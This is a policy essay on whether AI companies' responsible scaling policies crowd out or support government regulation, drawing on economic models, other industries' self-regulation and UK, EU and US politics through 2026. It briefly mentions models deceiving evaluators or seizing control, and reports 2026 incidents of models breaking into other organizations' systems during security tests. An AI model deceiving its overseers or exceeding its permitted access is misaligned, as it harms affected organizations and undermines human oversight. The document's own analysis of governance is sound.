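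The last mechanism was a public standard. When a company publishes thresholds and safeguards, outsiders can check whether it meets them, which they can't do with a general promise to be careful. Christiano wanted critics to use the policies this way, both to press companies to improve and to convince lawmakers that requirements should be stronger. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky made a small comparison of the kind Christiano hoped for. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had said which safeguards went with which capability, while Google DeepMind had left itself to decide case by case.

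One of the people who had helped draft the test methods in Anthropic's policy warned that a company that publishes a policy may draw more criticism than one that publishes nothing, because critics have a document to examine. Companies could then learn to say as little as possible about safety. The drafter proposed that critics of any policy also name the prominent companies that had none, and say that having none was worse.

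A strength of the defence is that these mechanisms don't require much trust in the companies. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hubinger argued that people should ask whether a policy makes good legislation easier or harder, and set aside the company's motives. A legislature can learn from a company's test results even if the company published its policy purely for show. But the endorsers had little evidence about legislatures. Christiano said he was no expert, but had the impression that people with more policy experience broadly agreed with him. He also said he had mostly seen RSPs discussed where the likely alternative was less action. That would explain why they looked purely beneficial to him, but it leaves open how well they would work where stronger action was possible.

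### Karnofsky's floor argument

Karnofsky anticipated the critics' fear that governments would either not regulate or simply copy RSPs into law. He argued from two cases that the risk was fairly low and worth taking.

Karnofsky expected that if there were strong political support for rules well beyond what companies would accept, lawmakers would treat any industry-backed scheme as a minimum and legislate upward from it, so the RSPs would do no harm. Without that support, strict law would not pass whatever the advocates did, and it would then be a major benefit if industry standards at least included conditional pauses.

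This is a good argument if the policies have no effect on whether political will turns out strong or weak. Karnofsky did not state that premise, and the critics charge that it is false. As an invented example, suppose that strong political will produces strict law, worth 100, and that weak political will produces an outcome worth 20 with company policies and 10 without them. If the chance of strong political will is 30 per cent either way, the policies raise the expected value from 37 to 44. But if they lower that chance, the gain shrinks, and below about 21 per cent they do more harm than good. The break-even point is this close to 30 per cent because strict law is worth so much more than the other outcomes. It would be much lower for someone who thinks strict law is only slightly better than a good company policy.

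Wasil had already challenged the premise, writing that the odds of meaningful policy "are not independent of our actions". Karnofsky seems to have accepted that this applied to his own conduct. He wrote that he did not want to be even a small obstacle if more people agreed with him than he thought, and that people might mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition. His remedy was for supporters of RSPs to say openly that they wanted stricter law, as he did in that post. This is sensible, but it can only work on officials who hear the call for stricter law as well as the support for RSPs.

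The premise could also be wrong in the defence's favour. If Christiano was right that the policies build momentum for regulation, they would make strong political will more likely, and the case for them would be better than Karnofsky claimed. The floor argument doesn't establish whether the policies raise or lower that likelihood. The answer depends on how industries and governments behave, and research on voluntary programmes elsewhere is relevant.

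I would not put much weight on Karnofsky's first case either way, because he gave no example of lawmakers treating an industry scheme as a minimum.

A legislature might just as easily treat the scheme as an opening position and negotiate something weaker. The second case also combines two different situations, one in which the legislature will pass nothing and one in which it will pass roughly what the companies already do.

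Karnofsky added that he found it "icky" to fight an improvement because people might confuse it with sufficient progress. A commenter replied that this misdescribed the dispute, because an RSP that people mistake for sufficient progress is not an improvement.

### Hubinger's route from company policy to government requirement

Hubinger went further than the others in describing how a voluntary policy would turn into law. His account depends on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, and he thought developers could already run these reliably with enough care. A safety evaluation measures when the model would try, and nobody knew how to run one reliably.

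In his account, companies first promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities. While models are still fairly weak, the policies rely almost entirely on capability evaluations to show that a model could not seize control even if it tried. The policies acknowledge that they do not yet specify the safety evaluations needed for stronger models. Governments see the system working and use it as the basis for "hard regulation". By the time models might be able to take over, researchers have learned to examine a model's inner workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving them, and governments require that examination. Companies that can't pass it have to stop until they can.

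Hubinger called this one particular story of success and did not claim it would happen by default. He asked for public pressure at every stage, including on governments to adopt the strongest conditions they could. He told people who wanted a pause to name the condition that would end it and to get that condition written into RSPs. He thought an RSP was still the best route for those who wanted a permanent stop, with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

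A commenter who defended the Future of Life Institute's call earlier that year for a pause objected that it matters who decides when a pause ends. A company that pauses until it believes its model is safe is under the same competitive pressure to resume as it was to scale. The commenter wanted companies to prove safety to an outside body first. Hubinger's later stages give governments that role, so the objection applies mainly to the years before governments act.

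He started with companies partly because he had seen more progress with them than with governments. He also claimed that voluntary commitments were historically one of the best ways to shape regulation, though he gave no historical example. He argued that if 80 per cent of an industry has committed to a safety standard and the rest has not, the obvious solution is for the government to make it mandatory. This is plausible, because companies that already accept a restriction have a reason to want their rivals bound by it too. But it doesn't give them a reason to support a law stricter than their own practice, which is what Karnofsky and Christiano wanted.

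Hubinger also argued that getting companies to adopt imperfect RSPs would make safety advocates more influential when they later asked for more. He cited research on US presidents which finds that success in Congress brings more success. People often think of political influence as a stock to save for the moment when it matters most, he said. Under Christiano's post he called this a "resource mindset", and he thought it was simply wrong about politics.

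The comparison with presidents is loose. A president who gets a bill through Congress has publicly beaten an opponent, while an advocate who persuades a company to publish a policy has won its cooperation. The company may get at least as much credit as the advocate, and can use it to argue against legislation. Hubinger's other point about early wins has a similar weakness. He noted that companies commit more readily to limits on future models because they are giving up potential value rather than present value. That makes the first promise easy to get, but once the future model exists, keeping the promise means giving up present value, and the company has strong reason to reconsider.

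### If-then commitments as a stopgap

People without the four endorsers' ties to Anthropic also supported the idea. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked major AI companies to lay out if-then commitments promptly "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors included several of the best-known researchers in the field and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most were academics, though one advised Google DeepMind and another took a job there after co-writing the paper.

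The request takes up one paragraph near the end of the paper, after a long list of demands on governments. The paper calls for regulators to require incident reports, whistleblower protections and registration of the most powerful systems, and to give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. It says governments should be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. It also says developers should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and should have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risk within limits that the government sets.

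This last demand separates the paper from the 2023 RSPs. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody could treat powerful frontier systems as safe until proven unsafe, because current tests miss too much. They liked the structure of if-then commitments and wanted laws that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones. But they put the burden of proof on the developer, as Wasil had wanted, and asked for independent scrutiny of the commitments. Regulators would then use the best company's commitments, "together with other inputs", to inform standards for everyone.

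The paper is hard to read as lending credibility to self-regulation, because even an official who read only its paragraph on if-then commitments would learn that they were temporary. This suggests that critics objected largely to the presentation, and that METR could have launched the same idea in September 2023 with much less controversy. It also shows that people could support if-then commitments without softening their demands for law.

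### Karnofsky's timetable

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, published in September 2024, a year after his first post, Karnofsky gave a rough timeline for turning company commitments into law. He suggested that over the next one to two years, more institutions might publish if-then commitments while companies improved their existing ones. Formal industry standards and outside audits could then become more important. Once practices were mature enough, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could base regulations on the commitments that had proved practical.

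He was blunter about voluntary action than he had been in 2023. He wrote that nobody should expect it to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that dangerous capabilities would get cheaper to develop over time, so developers who had made no commitments would build them too. If progress was very fast, the commitments might not be ready in time to contain the risks.

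He also answered part of Campos's complaint about vague thresholds. His example of a threshold was a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person would have a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. This doesn't limit overall risk, as Campos wanted, but an outsider could at least argue about the figure.

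In the same paper, Karnofsky advised policymakers that it was probably too early to require companies to follow specific if-then commitments, though they could encourage companies to write their own and ask about them in hearings. If the point of voluntary policies is to serve as a testbed, a legislature has a reason to wait for the results, and there will always be more to find out. Bengio and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for regulation immediately and relying on company commitments only until it was in place. Karnofsky's version gives a reason for delay, even though he wanted law in the end. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that the field should work more like a product team, releasing early and improving as it went. Legislatures rarely work that way, so the approach suits company policies better than statutes.

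The format spread beyond companies. A group of prominent researchers proposed a blueprint for AI policy that would match particular capabilities or harms with responses chosen in advance, and a writer at the news site Transformer called it strikingly similar to if-then commitments. This shows that the idea reached people who write policy proposals, but not that it reached legislators.

### What would have counted against the defence

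Christiano set the clearest test when he said he would have reservations if RSPs made regulation harder. It would be evidence of this if officials declined to legislate because the companies had policies, or if companies successfully used their policies to argue against a bill. The absence of law alone would be weak evidence against the floor argument, because strict law may have had no chance of passing anyway, as in Karnofsky's second case.

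The defence would fail if a legislature with strong public support for regulation passed a law that required less than the leading companies had already promised, because lawmakers would not be treating those promises as a minimum. It would also be weaker if companies relaxed their policies before any law made them binding, since a minimum that companies can lower is a weak basis for legislation.

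A law that only matches company practice would fulfil the part of Hubinger's account in which governments turn the policies into requirements, but it would not satisfy Karnofsky's view that regulation should be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Defenders now cite California's SB 53 and similar laws, and how much those laws support their case depends partly on which of these standards they adopt.

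The testbed argument implies that policies would become more specific and more demanding as companies gained experience. Karnofsky told Campos that he expected company policies to improve faster than industry-wide standards do. If experience instead led companies to replace firm commitments with vaguer ones, legislators might still learn which promises companies find too burdensome to keep, but they would not have the tested rules that METR had hoped to give them. Karnofsky reassessed the approach in 2026, around the time his timetable had suggested that the practices might be ready for law.

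## Does industry self-regulation weaken the demand for law?

Economists and political scientists have studied how voluntary programmes in other industries affect later legislation since at least 2000. The critics feared what is usually called crowding out, in which voluntary action by an industry lowers the demand for binding rules. Corporate law scholars have raised the same worry. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark choices for corporate reform*, cites Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita's argument that companies' pledges to look after groups other than their shareholders can be counterproductive because they "deflect outside pressures" for government measures.

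### When a campaign for a law is worth its cost

A small model shows why sensible people might stop campaigning once an industry restrains itself. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. A campaign has a chance p of winning a law that gives people L units of protection. If it fails, they keep the protection v that companies already provide voluntarily. The campaign costs c. People who don't campaign have v, and people who do can expect pL + (1 − p)v − c. The campaign is therefore worthwhile only if

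p(L − v) > c

With c fixed at 2, the result depends on what company policies do to the other three numbers.

| Situation | p | L | v | p(L − v) | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company policies | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Policies that protect people | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | No |
| The same policies, and experience with them makes a law easier to pass | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
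| The same policies, and experience with them leads to a better law | 0.3 | 12 | 5 | 2.1 | Yes |

In the second row, the law is no longer worth fighting for because it would add less than before, not because anyone has lobbied or deceived anyone.

Critics of RSPs expect v to rise faster than p or L, at least as officials see it. Defenders expect the opposite, because Christiano's momentum and Karnofsky's wider coalition would raise p, and METR's testbed would raise L. Companies that already follow a rule may also fight it less, which would lower c. With v at 5, the campaign becomes worthwhile again once p rises above 0.4 or L rises above about 11.7. The regulatory capture Ellen fears would lower L, since a law that copies the companies' policies adds little except enforcement.

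Crowding out can still leave people better off. Without company policies, the campaign is worth 3 − 2 = 1. With v at 5 and no campaign, people have 5. A company that only wants to prevent the campaign can offer less, since any v above about 3.3 is enough, but even 3.3 is better than 1. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) developed the economic theory behind this, showing that companies can deter political action through voluntary restraint when such action is costly for consumers. Companies ordinarily deter rivals by making market entry less profitable, but here they deter the public from acting by making the public better off.

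This reassuring result holds only if people know how much protection they have. Suppose campaigners and officials believe that v is 5 when it is really 1. A campaign would be worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which is more than it costs, but they value it at only 1.5 and don't campaign. Praise from respected safety advocates could do this kind of harm by raising people's estimate of v above its true value. The same advocates' calls for regulation could undo the harm by reminding people how much more protection a law would provide. The result also depends on the protection lasting, and a company can withdraw it after the campaigners have disbanded.

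Maxwell and colleagues also studied toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. This supports the half of the theory in which fear of law produces restraint, but it doesn't show that the restraint then prevented laws. Conservationists may also have influenced companies in other ways, such as boycotts. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants voluntary policies to work, because if the threat of law is what makes companies careful, anything that weakens the demand for law will also make them less careful.

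*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2017) models a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it and, in some cases, a regulator. Without a regulator, the option of self-regulation helps activists who are willing to keep up a costly boycott, because the company may give in. With a regulator, the results reverse, and the company regulates itself to preempt public rules. The model also implies that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. How much the delay matters depends on the hazard. A few more years of wasteful packaging would do limited harm, but Campos expected the risks from AI to rise steeply within a few years.

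### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The most direct evidence for the critics comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in which Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation organization Audubon helped them reach the activists. The policies included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

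The study shows that officials can respond as Campos and Wasil feared, and so can activists, who might seem the hardest to satisfy. But it measured what people wanted after learning of a voluntary programme, not what a legislature does after months of hearings and lobbying.

Hubinger claims that once 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a standard, making it mandatory is the obvious next step. Malhotra and colleagues found that support for strict rules falls most when the whole industry participates. These can both be true if the remaining 20 per cent sustain the case for a law, because everyone else can object to a few holdouts. If so, persuading the last companies to sign would be good for safety in the short run but would hurt the campaign for a law.

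Dana and Nadler (2019) got a different result in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Their two studies examined how companies' adoption of politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, affected public support for laws requiring those practices. Support might fall if people think the companies are already handling the problem, or rise if the companies' action persuades people that there is a problem. Dana and Nadler found that company announcements can increase support, though the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They suggested that legislators might use corporate endorsements in their own public information efforts.

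These results need not conflict. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' own. Voluntary action may make people more willing to write it into law but less willing to go beyond it. This reading is plausible but uncertain, because the studies also differ in other respects. If correct, it would support Hubinger's expectation that governments would turn company policies into requirements, and count against Karnofsky's and Christiano's hope for something stricter.

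Two more points in Dana and Nadler's review of earlier research support the defence. Some companies may adopt costly standards to trigger tougher regulation, because that regulation will cost their rivals more. Companies also sometimes become more receptive to activists' demands after giving in once. This is a closer parallel to Hubinger's claim about early wins than his own comparison with US presidents.

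It is harder to say how far this carries over to AI. Most people can picture food without plastic packaging and decide whether a company's promise to use less of it is good enough, but very few can judge a promise to secure model weights against theft. Everyone else has to rely on experts, so expert praise probably matters more for AI than for packaging. But a company that publishes an RSP is also announcing that it may soon build a product capable of helping someone kill thousands of people. An ordinary environmental pledge contains no such warning, and the warning could easily have the second effect Dana and Nadler describe, in which voluntary action alerts people to the problem.

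### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is the best-known case of an industry writing safety rules for itself after a disaster. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association had been founded more than a century earlier to protect its members from harmful government regulation.

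The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not done so.

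King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. The first is that self-regulation fails without penalties, because bad performers join to hide among good ones and members promise more than they do. The second is that embarrassment in front of other executives, shared values and the exchange of good practice can keep companies in line. They compared members with non-members and examined how the programme had affected behaviour. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong informal pressure, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

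They also describe how such a programme could mislead outsiders. When companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, the differences help people identify the bad ones. A common code acts as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, and after an accident a company can point to its membership as evidence that it took care. In the model, people see a high v where the true v is low. RSPs resemble Responsible Care in that each company sets its own targets, but an if-then commitment is more definite than a promise of ongoing reduction.

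The demand for law survived the programme, at least among its critics. Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000) records that British critics used the tenth anniversary to press for stronger regulation and an end to self-regulation. In the United States, *Environmental Ethics*, an undated essay by someone who spent seven years on the association's Public Advisory Panel, concludes that self-regulation could achieve part of what regulation does, but that this was "not even remotely" enough. The industry abolished the panel in 2000 and a successor in 2006. The panel member's position roughly parallels that of METR and Christiano, who also advised on a voluntary scheme while saying that law was necessary. These cases show that people can do both, though these critics may never have been people whom a voluntary programme would satisfy.

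Research on the programme led to changes. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox told the paper that the industry had been getting cleaner, but mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and usually have impartial checks. So criticism can strengthen a voluntary scheme, as Christiano hoped it would for RSPs, but here the changes were to the industry's own rules.

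### Where voluntary practice and law grew together

Eggs are a better case for the defence. According to Choices' *Do consumers really know what cage free is and what it entails*, ten US states were trying to phase out conventional egg sales by 2026, through ballot initiatives and legislation, while companies were making their own commitments to cage-free eggs. The commitments did not rule out legislation. It is less clear whether they helped, because the same campaigns and public concern could have produced both.

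Cage-free farming may have been easier to write into law than Responsible Care for two reasons. A cage-free rule is simple enough for voters to understand and an inspector to check, whereas Responsible Care had 100 management practices and no required result. Campaigners could also take the cage-free rule straight to voters where ballot initiatives were available. A handful of cases can't establish that these differences were decisive. If they were, the parts of an RSP most likely to become law are the ones an official can check easily, such as whether a company has published a policy, rather than those that are much harder to check, such as whether the policy is strict enough.

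The American nuclear industry combined self-regulation with law in another way. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses its members' plants. The institute twice chose to share its assessments with the federal nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The industry's assessments had force because a public authority could act on them. Companies publishing AI policies in 2023 had no comparable licensing authority to report to, so the nuclear example supports using voluntary checks alongside law but gives no reason to expect those checks to lead to law.

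It is also hard to separate cause from effect when comparing industries. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as a weak tool when political opposition has already ruled out an environmental tax. An industry with a voluntary code and no law might look like a case of crowding out even though the law could not have passed anyway. This is Karnofsky's second case, in which strict regulation fails whatever advocates do. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who hears about a voluntary programme.

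### What surveys show about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments change support for regulation. In the closest experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Reassurance about AI can evidently weaken demand for regulation. But an RSP contains both reassuring and alarming messages, and the experiment does not show which would have the stronger effect.

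In a larger study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers measure how much each feature mattered. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Government control beat self-regulation by only about a quarter of that margin. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and for AI in the workplace people showed no clear preference between the two. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

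These results suggest that the public cares much more about safety than about who provides it. RSPs could therefore reduce demand for law, because people who mainly want safety might accept it from a company they believed. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more, while trust in technology companies has no significant association with support. An earlier US survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that the link between trust in companies and support for regulation depends on whether the analysis includes perceived risk. So if RSPs reduce public demand for law, they probably do it more by making AI seem less dangerous than by increasing trust in the companies.

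Most Americans do not seem to believe the companies. In August 2023, shortly before the first RSP, a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to a list kept by Public Citizen, a campaign group. The same poll found 56 per cent support for a federal AI agency. But Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which only 49 per cent of Americans had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI.

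Nearly three years later, the demand for law was still strong. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults. Four in five wanted the federal government to have the power to block the release of an AI system it found to pose a risk. Forty-three per cent thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly for the public's protection. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI.

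These polls rule out a collapse in public demand but not a smaller effect. Nobody knows how many people would have wanted regulation if the companies had published nothing, and AI changed enormously in those years. Answering a poll also takes no money and little effort, whereas the model concerns whether people will put both into a campaign. And the critics worried mainly about officials and activists, two of the three groups that Malhotra and colleagues studied.

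A better test would give officials one of three accounts of an AI company's policy: the policy alone, the policy with praise from a respected safety researcher, or the policy with both that praise and the researcher's statement that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. If the critics are right, praise will lower support for strict law and the added statement will not restore it. If Karnofsky was right that supporters could prevent the harm by openly asking for more, officials who read the statement will support strict law at least as much as those who read only the policy.

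## How governments used voluntary AI commitments from 2023 to 2026

Governments' conduct since 2023 gives some evidence about how officials respond to voluntary commitments, though nobody has tested this experimentally. Three questions bear on the charge in each case: whether officials cited voluntary commitments as a reason to wait, whether they relied on the safety advocates who had backed RSPs, and what happened next. The absence of a law is weak evidence by itself, because most proposed laws fail for reasons unrelated to company promises.

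### Bletchley and Control AI's campaign

The British government put responsible capability scaling on the agenda of its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, chaired one of the eight roundtables on the first day, about what frontier developers should do to scale responsibly. Control AI, founded in October 2023, campaigned to stop governments from endorsing responsible scaling. It argued that responsible scaling policies only looked cautious and would let companies make their models more powerful without limits.

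In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI claims that it reversed the endorsement of scaling policies, ensured that the summit's communiqué did not endorse them, and led Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to refuse to use the term when expressly asked.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to, does not mention responsible scaling policies. It does encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities, which loosely describes part of such a policy.

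Other British documents did use the term. Five days before the summit, the British list of recommended practices had put responsible capability scaling first. The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) credit companies with significant progress on "responsible, risk-informed, capability scaling policies" and urge them to improve these within months. At most, Control AI kept the term out of the one document that every government had to accept, without reversing the British endorsement. Even that omission might have happened without a campaign, since a text that has to suit both China and the United States tends to lose specific language. The only source for Sunak's refusal is Control AI's own account.

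The summary of Donelan's roundtable also states that company policies are "just the baseline" and do not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. This is close to Karnofsky's floor argument and the opposite of what Campos expected officials to conclude. Participants in another roundtable, on the role of scientists, concluded that the burden of proving safety should remain with the companies selling AI, as Wasil wanted. But the government published the summaries as chair of the summit, not as British policy, so they were not binding on anyone.

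Sunak did want to wait, but for a different reason. In a speech the week before the summit, he said Britain would not rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also said companies should not be left to assess their own models, so he set up a public institute to test them, now called the AI Security Institute.

More voluntary commitments followed Bletchley. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments had helped make RSPs normal practice for AI companies without making them law. This produced more documents that a legislature could later draw on, but it neither crowded out legislation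 nor served as a step towards it.

### Britain's missing bill

The critics' strongest example is what Britain did afterwards. In February 2024, the Conservative government said it would consider legislating for the most capable models only if it was not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Labour won the election that July and promised in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later there was no bill and no consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece that called for legislation. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress by September 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

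In August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the current framework no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explains that this framework relies on existing regulators and on voluntary agreements, under which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the AI Security Institute examine their models before release. By their own officials' accounts, two governments from different parties had therefore treated voluntary measures as a reason to delay legislation, which is a form of crowding out.

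But Narayan was defending an arrangement in which a public body does its own testing, whereas under an RSP the company tests its own model and decides what the results mean. A minister can therefore have confidence in the institute without having any in the companies' policies. The British agreements have a different weakness, because Britain cannot insist on them. The Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed its tests by October 2026.

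Ministers had other reasons to postpone a bill. They wanted Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and the country depends on American and Chinese models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI's finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. A government worried about losing access to models might have postponed a bill even if companies had made no commitments.

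The UK government's language changed after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson in September as saying that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". On 12 October Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. In a speech the same day, he promised to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

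A week later, the government did table an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes it, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Miller, who wants the bill to go further, describes in *Cyber security* a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. On either reading, the amended bill deals with cyberattacks on essential services and falls well short of the requirements on developers that the King's Speech had promised.

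On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He proposed four international guardrails covering human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for the public good. He hopes the G20 will agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on them in November 2027. When MPs asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that the international principles should come first. He had previously justified waiting on the grounds that voluntary arrangements were working. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for legislation. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

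In the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute and on his conversations with the heads of AI laboratories, of whom he said, "Even they are becoming worried". He did not cite the advocates of RSPs as a reason for confidence in the companies. Among the developments that caught British lawmakers' attention that year, Mondaq lists a warning from Hubinger, one of the four endorsers of 2023, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

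Calls for AI legislation also continued outside the government. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law in September 2026. Control AI has gathered support from more than 100 parliamentarians for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which Control AI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

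In Britain, voluntary measures therefore crowded out legislation to some extent among ministers, who cited them for more than two years as a reason to postpone a law. Of these measures, ministers had most confidence in the government's own tests. The lack of a bill would be hard to trace to anything METR, Christiano, Karnofsky or Hubinger wrote.

### The three-country proposal in the European Union

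In the European Union, France, Germany and Italy openly proposed codes of conduct in place of law. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to include duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, in the EU's AI Act. That November, with negotiations nearly over, the three governments circulated a joint paper that opposed such rules as untested and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce them later if companies broke the code.

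Under "mandatory self-regulation", the law requires a company to have a code but leaves most of the content to the industry. The three governments took their model from the G7, whose members had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI on 30 October, and from an article in the draft Act that encouraged voluntary codes. The G7 code had something in common with RSPs, since its many provisions included publishing risk management policies. But the governments' argument owed little to the safety advocates. The governments held that the danger lay in how people used AI and not in the models themselves, which is roughly the reverse of what METR and Karnofsky believed. They also wanted to protect European developers, and France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against the duties.

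Binding duties survived mainly because the Act was already so far along. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law that left these models out, and the three governments could not get the rest of the Act without Parliament's agreement. The compromise of December 2023 requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. Codes remained in the Act as a way for companies to show that they meet these duties.

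This attempt to crowd out legislation failed. It still shows that the critics were right to expect some governments to prefer codes to law, and that this could happen within weeks of the first RSPs. Comparing Britain with the EU also suggests that voluntary codes do less harm to a law that legislators have already drafted and voted for than to one that a government has only promised, but the two differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

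### The Biden administration's bridge

The Biden White House had called its 2023 commitments a bridge to government action. On 30 October that year, President Biden signed an executive order that used emergency powers over industry to make some of the promised testing and information-sharing compulsory. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming. Biden said when he signed the order that Congress still needed to act.

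Congress did not pass a law on frontier AI, and President Trump revoked the executive order, including its duty to report, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Karnofsky had warned in 2023 that the next president would probably overturn a moratorium based on executive orders, a much stricter measure than the duty to report.

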